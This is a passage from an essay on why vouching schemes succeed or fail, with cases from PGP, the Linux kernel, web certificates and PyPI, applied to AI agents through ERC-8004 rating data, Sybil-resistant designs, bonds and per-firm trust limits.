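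The Linux kernel's scheme has lasted even though the project publishes who signed whose key. This exposure probably matters a great deal to a few people with dangerous enemies and much less to everyone else. Of the six explanations, exposure has the least evidence behind it.

### What people think a vouch means

People may hold back because they don't know what they would be promising, as some PGP users did.

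A vouching scheme can succeed even when people overlook or misunderstand its signals, as website certificates did. Herley cites research in which people failed to notice the browser's padlock, and some thought a picture of a padlock on the page itself meant the site was secure. Certificates still spread, because the browser interprets them for the user.

The damage is different in ERC-8004, where the unclear meaning of ratings did not stop people from submitting them but made their average useless to a relying party. The designers deliberately let reviewers enter almost any number under any label. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings labelled "review". The middle half ranged from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On another blockchain, 730 entries in the same field gave an agent's revenue.

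### Waiting for others to join

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studies security tools that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose 100 people can each join such a scheme for $10, and each member gains 50 cents from every other member. If everybody joins, each person gets $49.50 for $10. But the first person gets nothing, and anyone who joins when there are fewer than 20 members loses money. The scheme may therefore never start, although all 100 people would be better off with it.

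Schemes that prove who sent something have the extra difficulty that a recipient cannot tell whether an unsigned message is forged or comes from an honest sender who has not joined. Accepting unsigned messages gives up most of the protection, but rejecting them cuts the recipient off from everyone outside the scheme. Ozment and Schechter's solution is to give recipients a secure way to learn which senders always sign. A missing signature is suspicious when the sender is known to always sign, which is why the missing attestations on two of the malicious Ultralytics releases stood out.

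They list six ways to get past the slow start, and several of the cases in the table match one:

- require everybody to join, as kernel.org does for its account holders
- require enough people to join that the rest follow
- bundle the scheme with something useful, as PyPI's attestations came with a publishing tool
- start inside one organisation, where members mostly deal with each other
- get a group to join together
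- cut the cost, as Let's Encrypt did by giving certificates away

Website encryption needed more than one of these to spread. By 2006, Visa and Mastercard had made online merchants encrypt their sites, but fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use, compared with 40 million names ending in .com. The requirement worked for the merchants it covered, but encryption did not spread much further. It became normal only after certificates were free and browsers had begun to label sites without them.

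PyPI's old PGP signatures, which the installation program ignored, are the best evidence that schemes fail when no relying party demands them. Argent fits this explanation less well, because it required a guardian but owners could meet that requirement without asking a friend, so demanding vouching does not guarantee that people will do it.

### Easier substitutes

In Markert and colleagues' pilot, an emailed link was far faster than trusted contacts, and few people would probably choose the contacts if they had both. The easier tool can also be the more secure one. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle studied SSH, a program for controlling remote computers that largely replaced an insecure older one. They attribute its success to the fact that it did the same job and was easier to use, and found that it mattered little how many other people had switched.

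Encrypted storage counts against this explanation. Friends should be most useful there because there is no good substitute, yet few of the encrypted services that Blessing and colleagues examined offer recovery through friends. Providers may have seen little demand. Apple has declined to say how many customers turn on full encryption for their backups, but Blessing and colleagues expect the share to be tiny, partly because people fear losing their data.

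Weak demand from relying parties and the availability of easier substitutes explain the cases better than the other four explanations do. The effort a scheme requires matters mostly when a substitute already provides most of the benefit. Embarrassment is real but seems secondary, and the evidence on it comes from small or artificial studies.

### The argument from people to AI agents

Someone sceptical of vouching for AI agents might argue as follows:

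1. People seldom vouch for one another online, even when it would protect them.
2. They hold back because vouching takes effort and causes embarrassment, and few relying parties ask for it.
3. Vouching for AI agents will have the same costs and the same lack of demand.
4. So vouching for AI agents will be little used, and nobody should build verification on it.

The first premise is true of PGP, false of the Linux kernel and unproven for recovery contacts and guardians. The second is partly right, but the evidence is better for weak demand than for effort or embarrassment. The third fails because an agent can sign a statement in a fraction of a second and has no friendship to strain.

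The argument therefore doesn't show that agents' vouches will be rare, and early evidence contradicts that claim. ERC-8004 collected more than 150,000 ratings in its first three and a half months. But the ratings were of such poor quality that they seem to support the argument's other conclusion, that nobody should build verification on agents' vouches, better than the argument itself does.

Software can automate signing without supplying the judgement behind a signature. Two of the malicious Ultralytics releases had valid attestations. But an agent that hires another agent learns something worth passing on, such as whether the work arrived and whether it was good. ERC-8004 has a place to attach proof of payment or a record of the task.

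Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Some reviewers might have been real customers who left out the proof, so the researchers also checked payment records on one of the blockchains, Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of payment that agents normally accept.

An honest reviewer's software could attach the proof with almost no extra work, so the proof is probably missing because the standard does not require it. The lack of a relying party that demands evidence is the explanation from human vouching that applies best to machines.

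### One operator, many vouchers

An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, and the copies can vouch for one another in bulk. Most of the 170,000 registrations on ERC-8004 were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description and at least one working service. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents.

Xiong and colleagues then traced where reviewers' first funds came from. On the three blockchains, 59%, 74% and 91% of reviewers belonged to groups with a common source. A shared source does not prove a shared owner, but the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores under the same labels. Without the suspect ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

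The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule by opening a new wallet. Ratings also have practically no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 by adding ten ratings of 100, which would cost about three cents in fees on Base. The typical agent needed only one additional rating.

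The obvious fix is to count owners instead of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a thousand endorsements from one owner count as at most one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would extend this to agents that other agents create.

This brings back the problem of checking that each owner enrols only once. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that existing proofs of personhood depend on bodies or social networks, which agents lack, and that nobody has shown how to keep agents unique without trusting a single registrar. Owners also have reasons to hide their connection to their agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists threats a system must handle, including owners who deny responsibility for their agents and swarms of agents that each have a valid identity.

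Even honest agents with different owners may not be independent. If five of them run on the same model, a trick that fools one may well fool all five, and requiring three of the five to vouch would then protect little better than requiring one.

### Checks that people would skip

Software can refuse every invalid credential, while people learn to ignore warnings, often with good reason. In 2009 Herley could find no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anybody, and virtually every warning users saw was a false alarm. If software's rules produce many false alarms, enforcing them consistently will also turn away honest visitors.

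Whether a business switches on strict checks depends on how many honest agents already sign. Suppose 100 unsigned agents visit a shop. Ninety-nine are honest and bring in $2 each, and one steals $50. The shop makes $148 by admitting them all, so it has no reason to insist on signatures. If 80 of the honest agents start signing, the unsigned group shrinks to 19 honest agents and the thief. Admitting that group loses the shop $12, so its software should refuse them.

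This is a more hopeful version of Ozment and Schechter's tipping point. Agents may reach it faster than people did with PGP, because a few companies run many of them and can turn on signing for all of them at once. The last honest agents to sign would be at a disadvantage, though, and they would probably belong to small developers.

Strict checks also have to cover the right facts. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) argues that a company receiving another company's agent should be able to check the agent's identity and also which model and instructions the agent is actually running. Few schemes in use today allow this.

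### Paying institutions to vouch

An institution can charge for vouching and cover the loss when it makes a mistake, which a friend can't easily do. Banks do both when they approve card payments. Herley found that American banks absorbed nearly all their customers' losses from online fraud, and that the rules on electronic transfers protected even a customer who had written a PIN on the card. This left customers little reason to be careful, but it gave banks a strong reason to build checks that didn't depend on customers' care. A similar rule for AI agents would put the loss from a bad vouch on a company that could help prevent such losses.

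Relying on institutions to vouch has disadvantages familiar from website certificates and identity checks. One careless authority can expose millions of people, and it is hard to stop relying on a large one. An institution can also refuse people, or charge more than they can pay. A hobbyist's AI agent may have much the same trouble getting verified as a person without a passport.

Deposits can make people or agents who vouch for others liable without anyone having to choose an institution in advance. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents put up a bond before taking on risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds them malicious or negligent. Some systems also give members influence in proportion to their deposits, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting one deposit among many identities, as *Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) explains.

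Deposits favour the rich, and they have to match what is at stake. A $100 bond is too small to deter a $10,000 theft. Somebody must also decide when an agent forfeits its bond, and this can go badly, as it did when Proof of Humanity members hunted for small mistakes.

### The case for peer vouching

Defenders of peer vouching can reply that these failures come from bad rules and are weak evidence against the idea itself. PGP relied on people signing keys for the benefit of strangers, and ERC-8004 lets anybody rate anything. The Linux kernel project asks colleagues to confirm only what they know, doesn't proceed without their confirmation, and has worked this way for 15 years. Agents could meet similar standards with a fraction of the effort.

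Peers also know things that institutions don't. A certificate authority can confirm that a supplier controls its domain, but only the supplier's customers know whether its invoicing agent makes mistakes. And when agents from different countries and companies meet, there may be no authority that both sides accept. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* treats this as a basic condition of the problem.

The strongest point in the reply is that a network of vouches need not count identities. Under ERC-8004's specification, relying parties should choose whose ratings to include rather than average everyone's. PGP similarly ignored signatures from people its user had never rated. Xiong and colleagues object that the tools for choosing reviewers do not exist yet. *AgentValve* (2026) goes further by limiting how much trust each member extends to another.

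Suppose firm A will risk up to $20 on dealings with firm B, and firm C will risk up to $10. B is dishonest, so it creates a thousand false agents and has them promise one another millions of dollars. A and C can still lose at most $30 in total, because the false agents cannot raise the limits that honest firms have set. Neither firm needs to know how many of B's agents are real.

This answers the objection that agents can vouch for each other in bulk. A and C must still judge how far to trust B, though, and a new firm that nobody knows has a limit of zero until somebody takes the first risk on it or an institution vouches for it.

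The limits also add up. If 1,000 firms each allow B $20, B can take $20,000 in total, and an attacker as patient as the one behind XZ would do honest work until all 1,000 firms had granted that limit. Each firm would still lose no more than the $20 it agreed to risk, whereas a rating of 99 out of 100 sets no limit on the loss.
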